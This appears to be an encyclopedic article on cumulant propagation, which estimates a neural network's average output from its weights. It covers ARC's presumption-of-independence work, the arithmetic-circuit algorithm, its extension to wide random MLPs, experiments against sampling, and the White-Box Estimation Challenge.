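# Cumulant propagation: estimating a neural network's average output from its weights

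## Cumulants, the presumption of independence and the 2022 algorithm

Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of a computation over random inputs without running the computation on any of them. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and goes through the computation one operation at a time, approximating the cumulants of each new intermediate value. Cumulants are a family of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance, and the estimate is the approximate mean of the final value. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, who all worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, published the first version in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), for circuits of additions and multiplications. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) adapts the method to neural networks.

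The usual way to estimate such an average is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the computation on N random inputs and averaging the results. This requires no knowledge of what happens inside the computation. The mean squared error (MSE) equals the variance of a single run's output divided by N, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

Sampling does badly on rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a million, a thousand runs will miss it 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of zero. ARC wants another method because a dangerous output from an AI system may be too rare to appear in any sample a developer could practically draw. In an extreme case from Christiano and colleagues, distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits a short argument from the circuit's structure is enough.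 They also hope that such an argument would explain why the average has its value, though they concede that they cannot make this difference from sampling precise.

### The presumption of independence

An exact calculation is usually infeasible because the intermediate values of a computation depend on one another in too many ways to track. Christiano and colleagues therefore build on a default guess called the presumption of independence. When we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if we find a connection.

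Their main example, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, is estimating the number of twin primes below a large number N. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N has a probability of roughly 1/ln N of being prime, and so does the number two above it. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate. If the two events were independent, it would be roughly 1/ln² N, and there would be about N/ln² N pairs.

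A few connections between the events are easy to find. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers its chance of being prime by a quarter. With the matching corrections for 5, 7, 11 and so on, the estimate is about 30% above the first guess.

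A revision can also overturn the estimate entirely. For pairs of primes x and x + 1, the same reasoning gives the same initial estimate of N/ln² N, but one number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The expected number of twin primes grows without limit as N grows, and also presuming that different pairs are independent gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. The same argument would have given a probability of 1 for x and x + 1, so this probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection.

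Proof is much harder because it has to exclude every such connection. Han (2026) reported in September, in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the statistician and OpenAI researcher Weijie Su had used AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, improving the previous bound of 246. Su said the twin prime conjecture itself was still far from solved.

### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often reason this way, but informally. Christiano and colleagues wanted a formal counterpart to the proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof of a statement is valid. If the proof is invalid, the verifier's output doesn't show whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator, as they define it, takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, even when the set is empty. Further arguments can change the guess.

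*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Without any arguments, the sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit and therefore 90 for the sum. An argument that computes the sixth digit of √101, which is 5, should move the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which moves the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

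In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Estimates respect proofs. Given a proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
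- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The properties about irrelevance and independence are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" for arguments in general. Linearity rules out some plausible estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing further can be proved about them. This estimator gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and cumulant propagation was their best attempt.

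### Cumulants

The presumption of independence lets us estimate the average product of two quantities with no known relation. A computation soon also requires the average of the product XYZ when only the pairwise relations between X, Y and Z are known. Cumulants give a default guess for this harder case.

The cumulant of a group of variables, written κ(X₁, …, Xₙ), comes from a formula that breaks the average of a product into contributions from smaller groups. A partition of the variables is a way of dividing them into non-empty blocks. For each partition, multiply together the cumulants of its blocks; the sum of these products over all partitions is E[X₁X₂…Xₙ]. Two variables have two partitions, so E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y). Three variables have five. Solving for the cumulants one order at a time gives:

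κ(X) = E[X]

κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]κ(Y, Z) − E[Y]κ(X, Z) − E[Z]κ(X, Y) − E[X]E[Y]E[Z]

The first-order cumulant is the mean and the second-order cumulant is the covariance (or the variance, when both variables are the same). The third-order cumulant is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances.

Setting κ(X, Y) to zero gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], the presumption of independence. Similarly, setting κ(X, Y, Z) to zero gives an estimate of E[XYZ] from the known means and covariances. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose assuming by default that any cumulant one has not worked out is zero, which amounts to presuming that the variables have no interaction beyond those already noticed.

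For a Gaussian distribution, the guess of zero is exact for all cumulants of third order and above. This follows from an equivalent definition of cumulants as the coefficients, up to factorials, in the power series of ln E[exp(t₁X₁ + … + tₙXₙ)]. For jointly Gaussian variables, this logarithm is a quadratic polynomial in the t's, with the means in its linear terms and the covariances in its quadratic terms. Stopping at covariances is therefore the same as treating the variables as jointly Gaussian. Among distributions with given means and covariances, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, which loosely means that it makes the fewest extra assumptions.

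### The algorithm for arithmetic circuits

An arithmetic circuit is a list of nodes. Each node is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes. The last node is the output. In the 2022 algorithm, the inputs z₁, z₂, … are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

The simplest version, mean propagation, keeps one number per node, its estimated mean. An input has mean 0, and a constant's mean is its value. At a sum the algorithm adds the two means, which introduces no new error, and at a product it multiplies them, which is the presumption of independence. It fails even on very small examples such as z₁ × z₁, the square of an input, where it estimates a mean of 0 but the true mean is 1.

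Covariance propagation also keeps a variance for every node and a covariance for every pair. For a product of nodes a and b, the mean becomes E[a]E[b] + κ(a, b), which is exact if the stored numbers are. The covariance of ab with an earlier node j becomes κ(a, j)E[b] + κ(b, j)E[a]. This formula leaves out the term κ(a, b, j), which amounts to guessing that it is zero.

In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the two factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the mean of the product as 0 × 1 = 0. But the factors are correlated, because z₂ appears in both. Covariance propagation starts from the variance of z₂, which is 1. It then computes the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₂, which is 1, and uses that to compute the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂, which is also 1. Adding this covariance to the product of the means gives an estimate of 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. This is the exact mean, since the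 product expands to z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂², where the first three terms average 0 and z₂² averages 1.

Covariance propagation can give the wrong mean for longer products. Suppose a circuit computes w = z², then w², then w² × w, which is z⁶. Covariance propagation correctly finds a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 for w, and a mean of 3 for w². For the covariance of w² with w it gets 2 + 2 = 4, so its estimate for the mean of z⁶ is 3 × 1 + 4 = 7. The true mean is 15, and the missing 8 is κ(w, w, w), the third-order cumulant that the algorithm set to zero.

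The full algorithm extends the same bookkeeping to cumulants of any order. Write R for any list of other nodes. Sums are easy: κ(a + b, R) = κ(a, R) + κ(b, R). For products the rule is

κ(ab, R) = κ(a, b, R) + Σ κ(a, S) κ(b, T),

where the sum runs over every way of splitting R into two groups S and T, either of which may be empty. With R empty this is the formula for the mean of a product, and with a single node in R it is the covariance formula with κ(a, b, j) put back. The rule is an identity. Errors arise only when the right-hand side calls for a cumulant that the algorithm has not stored, because the algorithm then uses zero. (The pseudocode in the 2022 paper has a misprint at this point, with x_a in both factors of the sum. The second factor needs x_b; otherwise the mean of a product would contain E[a]² where it should contain E[a]E[b].)

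A circuit with m nodes has on the order of m² covariances and m³ third-order cumulants, and many of them may be negligible. In cumulant propagation, an "argument" is a list of cumulants worth tracking, and the algorithm treats every cumulant outside the list as zero. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), a list of the means and the three covariances in the chain above is enough. Combining arguments means merging their lists, so repetition and order make no difference. At low orders, a good list saves a modest amount of computation. For covariances, it reduces the running time from quadratic to linear in the circuit's size. At very high orders, it can reduce an exponential running time to a polynomial one.

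In 2022, Christiano and colleagues gave little evidence that these methods produce good estimates. They write that covariance propagation often did much better than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher orders improved the estimates further, but they report no measurements. They add that it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all.

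### Squares with negative averages

By their account, cumulant propagation has all six properties except respect for proofs. The algorithm can return a negative average for a square, even though it is trivial to prove that the square of a real number is never negative. Jenner (2022), a researcher who took no part in the work, also describes the algorithm as an attempt that can behave pathologically in a short summary titled *ARC paper*.

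Three variables are enough to produce the fault. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, let X and Y have covariance 0.9, let Y and Z have covariance 0.9, and leave the covariance of X and Z off the list. Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2κ(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2κ(X, Z).

Setting the missing covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2. But zero is impossible, because X and Z both follow Y so closely that their covariance must lie between 0.62 and 1. The maximum-entropy guess is that X and Z are related only through Y, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate +0.42.

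The simplest remedy for covariances is to track all of them, but that gives up the time saved by using a short list. Christiano and colleagues consider two matrix multiplications in a row, where the goal is to find the variance of each output, and only the covariances between neighbouring intermediate values are computed to save time. Suppose five such values have variance 1 and each has covariance 0.9 with the next. If an output alternately adds and subtracts them, treating the other covariances as zero gives it a variance of −2.2. The maximum-entropy guess gives about +1 and is quick to compute for a chain like this one. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether the method extends to arbitrary lists.

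Higher orders are worse. Let X have mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0, fourth cumulant 100 and fifth cumulant 0, with the sixth untracked and hence zero. The partition formula gives E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 = 103 and E[X⁶] = 15 + 1500 = 1515, so

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1515 = −9085.

(The paper gives −8485 because it uses 100 for E[X⁴]. The conclusion is the same.) Maximizing entropy does not solve the problem this time, because no maximum-entropy distribution exists. A Gaussian modified to have a tiny chance of a very distant value can have the large fourth cumulant while its entropy is arbitrarily close to that of a plain Gaussian. As the chance shrinks and the value moves further out, the sixth cumulant goes to infinity. Christiano and colleagues know of no general fix for higher orders that avoids an exponential slowdown. They think the same weakness explains why the algorithm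 can return probabilities below 0 or above 1 when it runs on an arithmetic version of a logical circuit.

They call replacing every negative answer with zero "highly unsatisfying", with some justice. A quantity that is never negative averages exactly zero only if it is always zero, so zero is a poor best guess for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². The replacement also discards the result of the calculation, since it amounts to assuming that the omitted terms exactly cancel the included ones. And it breaks linearity, because the estimate for the square would be 0 while the estimates for its six expanded terms still added up to −1.2. Ignoring the cumulants that cause negative answers would also avoid the problem, but those cumulants are real information about the circuit, and it is hard to find a principle for discarding some of them that would not discard nearly all.

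Even for an estimator with all six properties, more arguments can move the estimate further from the truth. In the example of the square roots, the correct digit of √101 moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, although the sum is 78. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three unknowns A, B and C, each +1 or −1. The initial estimate of A + B + C is 0. If A is 1 and the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, but a proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1, doubling the error from 1 to 2. When arguments are found at random, such setbacks happen by chance. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can do much more harm, for instance by revealing only the terms of a sum whose sign is opposite to that of the total. Letting two opponents take turns does not solve this problem. In one example by Christiano and colleagues, a third of the terms in an infinite sum are positive and twice as large as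 the negative ones, so the side arguing for a high value gains more with each turn, and the estimate grows without bound although the sum is finite. The researchers suspect that this can happen only with badly behaved quantities, but have no proof.

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues tried to formalise a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They found the direct versions awkward to use because these versions concern the estimator's guesses about its own output. Another version requires errors to average out over a known distribution of problems, but it can be computationally hard to satisfy. Even for the expected product of jointly Gaussian variables, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

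## How the algorithm passes through a neural network

The 2022 algorithm handles only addition and multiplication, but most neural networks also contain other operations. Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and four colleagues at ARC adapted it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network that alternates multiplication by a weight matrix with a nonlinear activation function applied to each neuron separately. They mainly use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The network has L hidden layers (its depth) and n neurons in each layer (its width).

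The inputs are n independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates the average value of each output. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate because it comes from the network's weights and structure rather than from sampled runs. The weights are random, as in a network before training. They are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the values in a ReLU network at about the same scale from layer to layer.

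The algorithm uses a particular network's actual weights to estimate its average output over inputs. Much of the theory of wide networks instead averages over the random weights, usually for a fixed input. That wouldn't help here, because the final weight matrix is as likely to be M as −M, so the average output over all random networks is exactly zero, even though a particular network's average output generally isn't. The researchers average over networks only afterwards, to measure the typical size of the errors.

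### The matrix step

Write x for the outputs of one layer's neurons and z = Wx for the values that enter the next layer's activation functions. Each z is a weighted sum of the x's, and cumulants are linear in each of their arguments, so this step introduces no new error. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each argument:

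κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Wₖ꜀ κ(xₐ, xᵦ, x꜀),

where the sum runs over all a, b and c. A network has n³ third-order cumulants per layer, and updating them takes on the order of n⁴ operations. In general, order r takes nʳ⁺¹. The maximum order K therefore largely determines the cost. K = 1 is mean propagation and K = 2 is covariance propagation.

### The activation step

ReLU has a kink at zero, so a Taylor series, which builds a polynomial from a function's derivatives at one point, cannot represent it. The algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which fits a polynomial over the whole range of values that a neuron is likely to receive. For an activation function f and a Gaussian variable Y with mean m and variance v, it begins

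f(Y) = c₀ + c₁(Y − m) + (c₂/2)[(Y − m)² − v] + …

The terms are uncorrelated with one another, and stopping at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error. The coefficient c₀ is the average of f(Y), c₁ is its average slope, and c₂ is its average curvature. For ReLU,

c₀ = m Φ(m/√v) + √v φ(m/√v) and c₁ = Φ(m/√v),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. The average slope is simply the probability that the neuron's input is positive, since ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

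Covariance propagation treats the inputs z as jointly Gaussian. Let Yᵢ be a Gaussian variable with the estimated mean and variance of zᵢ. The update is then:

- The new mean of neuron i is E[f(Yᵢ)].
- The new variance of neuron i is E[f(Yᵢ)²] − E[f(Yᵢ)]².
- The new covariance of two different neurons i and j is the old covariance of zᵢ and zⱼ, multiplied by the average slopes of both neurons.

The mean and variance require only one-dimensional integrals, which have exact formulas for ReLU. The covariance rule is an approximation even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. It is the first term of a series from Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*:

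Cov(f(Yᵢ), f(Yⱼ)) = Σ cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of size 1/√n, so its square and higher powers are much smaller.

The procedure for K = 2 starts with means of 0 and an identity covariance matrix. It alternates the two steps through all the hidden layers, then multiplies by the final weight matrix and returns the means.

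### An example with two neurons

Suppose two neurons receive jointly Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. After ReLU, each has mean φ(0) = 0.399. The average of its square is 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. Both average slopes are ½, which makes the covariance 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. (The full series gives 0.0258.)

A neuron in the next layer now adds the two outputs and applies ReLU again. The sum has mean 0.798 and variance 2(0.341) + 2(0.025) = 0.732. The algorithm treats the sum as Gaussian and estimates its mean after ReLU as 0.879. But both outputs are non-negative, so ReLU leaves their sum unchanged and the true mean is still 0.798. The estimate is 0.081 too high because a Gaussian with this mean and variance is negative about 18% of the time, and ReLU replaces those negative values with zero.

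The error comes entirely from the second activation step. In any network, the inputs to the first activation functions are weighted sums of Gaussian variables, so they are exactly Gaussian. Their means after activation are therefore exact, and the next matrix step adds no error. This makes the method exact for a network with one hidden layer, but generally not for deeper ones.

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large in a deeper network, using an example with one neuron per layer. The first neuron outputs 2 if a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs a constant α if it receives more than 3 and 0 otherwise. It never receives more than 2, so the true output is always 0. But the first neuron's output has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds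 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the estimate is about 0.023α. The error therefore grows without limit as α grows.

### Why width helps

In the two-neuron example, the sum was far from Gaussian because it had only two terms, both with positive weights. In a random network of width 256, each neuron adds 256 terms with weights of both signs. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is usually close to Gaussian. For example, consider a sum of 256 independent standard Gaussian variables, each passed through ReLU, with weights of equal size, half of them positive and half negative. Treating this sum as Gaussian overestimates its mean after a further ReLU by only about 0.04%.

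The higher cumulants shrink for the same reason. A typical weight has size 1/√n, so each term in a neuron's third cumulant contains a factor of about n^(−3/2). The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so n of them add up to about 1/n. In the fourth cumulant, each weight appears to the fourth power, which is always positive, so the terms don't cancel. Each has size 1/n², and n of them also add up to about 1/n.

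For polynomial activation functions, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove in general that a cumulant of order r has typical size at most of order n^((1−r)/2), or n^((2−r)/2) if every neuron in it appears an even number of times. As n grows, covariances shrink like 1/√n and third-order cumulants like 1/n, but a variance, where one neuron appears twice, does not shrink.

Raising K corrects for the remaining departure from a Gaussian. With third and fourth cumulants κ₃ and κ₄, the estimated mean of a neuron after activation becomes

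E[f(z)] ≈ c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24.

In the two-neuron example, the sum has a third cumulant of about 0.78, and c₃ is about −0.33. Adding the third-order term lowers the estimate from 0.879 to about 0.836 and removes roughly half of the error.

The inputs to the network are Gaussian, so all their third-order cumulants are zero. Activation functions create them out of covariances. If three different neurons i, j and k have correlated inputs, the curvature of f at neuron j produces a third-order cumulant of

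c₁(i) c₂(j) c₁(k) Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) Cov(zⱼ, zₖ),

and there are two similar terms with i and k in the middle position. To these the algorithm adds the third-order cumulant that the inputs already had, multiplied by the three average slopes. The general formula has one term for every way of linking the neurons into a connected group through cumulants of their inputs. The algorithm keeps only the terms large enough to matter at the chosen K.

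### Repeated neurons

Applying this formula directly would fail when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. The series for Cov(f(Yᵢ), f(Yⱼ)) also holds for i = j, where it gives the variance. But its terms then contain powers of the variance of Yᵢ, which does not shrink as width grows, so the later terms do not become negligible. For ReLU with an input of mean 0 and variance 1, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, while the true value is 0.341 at any width.

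The remedy is to treat the square of a neuron's output as a variable in its own right, with f² as its activation function, and to take a Hermite expansion of f² directly. Ordinary cumulants then follow from identities such as

κ(xᵢ, xᵢ) = E[xᵢ²] − E[xᵢ]²

κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ) = κ(xᵢ², xⱼ) − 2E[xᵢ] κ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Every cumulant on the right-hand side is between powers of different neurons, so its expansion can safely be cut short. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call these cumulants "power cumulants". The variance rule in covariance propagation is the simplest case.

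Repeated neurons also cause trouble at the cutoff between the orders the algorithm tracks and those it drops. The target mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ, so for K = 1 the typical error should be about 1/√n. Covariances between different neurons are small enough to ignore at that accuracy, but variances are not. Mean propagation in the 2026 version therefore tracks one extra number, the average variance across the layer. It estimates the variance of each zᵢ as this average multiplied by the sum of the squared weights leading into neuron i. One number is enough because random weights mix the neurons of a layer in roughly equal proportions.

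For every odd K, the cumulants of order K + 1 whose neurons come in pairs are likewise too large to drop. The algorithm again tracks a single number, their sum, called the full trace. For even K, all cumulants of order K + 1 are small enough to ignore. An augmented version of the algorithm keeps more of the information beyond order K, which reduces the error by a constant factor.

### Factorised storage

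For K = 3, the matrix step on the n³ third-order cumulants takes on the order of n⁴ operations per layer and dominates the cost. These cumulants are far from arbitrary, however. The activation step builds them mostly from products of two covariances that share a middle neuron, and there are only n choices for that neuron. The algorithm can therefore store the whole array as three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and J columns:

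κ(xₐ, xᵦ, x꜀) = Σ Aₐⱼ Bᵦⱼ C꜀ⱼ, summed over the columns j and averaged over the orderings of a, b and c.

To pass the array through a weight matrix, the algorithm replaces A, B and C with WA, WB and WC, without ever writing out the array in full. This takes on the order of n²J operations. Each activation step appends 6n new columns, so J is 6n after the first hidden layer, 12n after the second, and so on. All L layers together take on the order of n³L² operations, compared with n⁴L for the basic version.

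The factorised version gives exactly the same estimate, and the same idea reduces the amount of computation by a factor of the width n for every K of 3 or more. But its computation grows with the square of the depth L, so it can be slower in a deep, narrow network. For ReLU and K = 3, the leading terms in the counts of floating-point operations (FLOPs) are 30n³L² for the factorised version and (7/3)n⁴L for the basic one. By these terms, the factorised version uses fewer FLOPs when the width is more than about 13 times the depth.

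### The two theorems

Let ε be the typical error that one is willing to accept in each output. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each takes on the order of n² operations, for a total of n²/ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove two results about reaching a mean squared error of order ε²:

- The basic algorithm takes time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. The condition is that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the width grows.
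- The factorised algorithm takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling, if ε² is also at most of order 1/n².

Both hold for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, with the error averaged over the random weights as the width goes to infinity.

The running time depends on K, which the algorithm sets to the smallest value for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Since K − 1 would not have been enough, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε², so the basic algorithm's nᴷ⁺¹ operations are fewer than the n²/ε² that sampling takes. For example, when ε² = 1/n², covariance propagation takes on the order of n³ operations and sampling takes n⁴. The basic algorithm and sampling take about the same time only when ε² is just below a whole power of 1/n, because the algorithm then has to raise K by one for a tiny improvement in accuracy. Factorisation reduces the number of operations from nᴷ⁺¹ to nᴷ, which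 makes the algorithm at least n times faster than sampling even then.

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not cover the networks in the main experiments. The researchers expect they can extend the proofs to ReLU, but the formula for the activation step would then be an infinite series, which they do not expect to converge at a fixed width. They would have to show that a shortened series becomes accurate as the width grows. The limit on ε also restricts the theorems, because K has to stay bounded. For a narrow network of fixed width, they do not guarantee that a higher K will bring the error down to any desired level. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that they also do not guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

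### Earlier work on covariance propagation

Covariance propagation in neural networks is older than ARC's work, and most of its earlier developers wanted to know how uncertainty in the input affects a network's output. The formulas for the mean and variance of a Gaussian variable after ReLU go back at least to Frey and Hinton's *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (1999). In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (2018), Gast and Roth passed means and variances through whole networks but treated the neurons in a layer as independent. Ignoring covariances can cause large errors. In an example from Kuang and Lin, the output is the average of m neurons that all carry the same value, which has variance 1. The output's variance is also 1, but a method that treats the neurons as independent gives 1/m.

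Wright and colleagues used their series to calculate the missing covariances, and Kuang and Lin replaced the series with exact formulas for ReLU and several other activation functions. According to Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, the exact formulas make little difference in wide random networks because the terms they add are of lower order in the width. In the two-neuron example, they change the covariance from 0.0250 to 0.0258 and leave the final estimate at 0.879. Kuang and Lin also prove an error bound for small input variance. For smooth activation functions, their method's error shrinks with the square of the input's variance, while the error of a simple linear approximation is generally proportional to the variance.

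Fischer and colleagues described the use of higher cumulants in MLPs in 2022 but implemented only covariances. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) extended the method to arbitrarily high orders in a working algorithm and analysed how the algorithm's error shrinks with width. That analysis led to power cumulants and the extra trace. ARC writes that it found these details only after it had made outperforming random sampling the goal of its research.

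## Accuracy against sampling as networks get wider and deeper

The theorems don't specify how wide a network has to be before the algorithm beats sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared error over all output neurons and five random seeds. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ inputs (about 17 billion), far more than the compute budgets in the comparison allowed. They divided each error by the variance of a single run, so sampling with N inputs scores exactly 1/N.

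The researchers measured compute in FLOPs. Cumulant arrays are symmetric, so a straightforward program computes many entries several times. The researchers did not write code to avoid this, but they subtracted the redundant operations from the count. The reported FLOP counts are therefore those of a more efficient program than the one they ran.

At width 256, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. Sampling would need 100 times the FLOPs to reduce its error by a factor of 100. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm became less accurate than sampling when K reached 4. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

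The researchers also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with points that cover the input space more evenly. With scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard choice of points, it was 1 to 10 times better than plain sampling. This gain is far smaller than the algorithm's at two layers, and at best matches the low end of the algorithm's gain at four layers.

Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling is smaller in wall-clock time than in FLOPs. Matrix multiplications account for nearly all the FLOPs in both methods, and computers do them very efficiently. But cumulant propagation also needs many other operations, which add few FLOPs but take up most of its running time. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that better code would fix this, but they have not shown it.

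### Scaling with width and depth

For large widths, the measured error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse. For some deep, narrow networks, the error was more than ten times the variance of a single run, so running the network once on a random input would have given a better estimate.

The researchers also tested the algorithm without the separate treatment of repeated neurons and the extra trace for odd K. Without the trace, mean propagation assumes that every neuron's input has variance 1. As the theory predicts, the simplified algorithm's error stopped falling as width increased, and it could no longer compete with sampling.

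Depth works against the method. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error, divided by the variance of one run, is at most

c_K (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. Doubling the depth at K = 3 multiplies this bound by eight, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase. The error of sampling, measured in the same way, does not grow with depth at all.

Depth favours the algorithm even less when sampling is given the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes on the order of n²L operations and the factorised algorithm at K = 3 takes on the order of n³L², so sampling could use the same computation for a number of runs proportional to nL. If the algorithm's error grows as fast as the bound, the ratio of its error to sampling's is proportional to (L/n)³ × nL = L⁴/n². A network twice as deep would then have to be four times as wide for the algorithm to keep the same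 advantage.

The conjecture rests on a heuristic analysis. In the experiments at width 256, the error roughly followed Lᴷ at the larger depths, but the researchers drew lines with the predicted slope through the deepest point rather than fitting the slope to the data. They believe another sample-free algorithm could avoid the growth with depth, but leave finding one to future work.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

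In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on these results. ARC acknowledged in its announcement that its methods "break down as the depth grows". The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. ARC also encouraged contestants to use large language models (LLMs).

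An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron. According to AIcrowd's rules, the ranking depends on the mean squared error of the last-layer estimates, measured against a very large Monte Carlo run. A special library counts the program's FLOPs. If the program exceeds its FLOP budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

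The three rounds used different networks:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | FLOP budget per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced the move to 32 layers and a matching fourfold increase in the budget. In every round, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

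In Phase 1, the score was the error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, or by 0.1 if the program used less than a tenth. Lower scores are better. A plain sampler gets about the same score anywhere between 10% and 100% of the budget, because a tenth as many runs gives ten times the error.

This rule hurts covariance propagation, which uses little compute but cannot become more accurate with a larger budget. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, a participant's report written with Claude's assistance, Henry (2026) measured an error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for ARC's K = 2 code on 40 Phase 1 networks, about 39 times the error of Henry's own sampler. But Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, found that a similar method needs only about 0.8% of the budget.

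Henry also compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling at equal FLOPs in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), his LLM-assisted survey of the contest. The two were about level at width 256 and depth 32, with a median error ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.38). At 12 layers, the analytic method was more accurate at every width from 64 to 1,024. The depth at which sampling matched it rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

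### Why structured sampling led at 32 layers

The leading published entries in Phase 1 were mostly samplers with carefully chosen inputs. The output of a ReLU network without bias terms scales with the length of its input, so a sampler only has to choose directions and can account for the average length exactly. At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different groups are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of exactly 1/16 or −1/16, which spreads the points very evenly.

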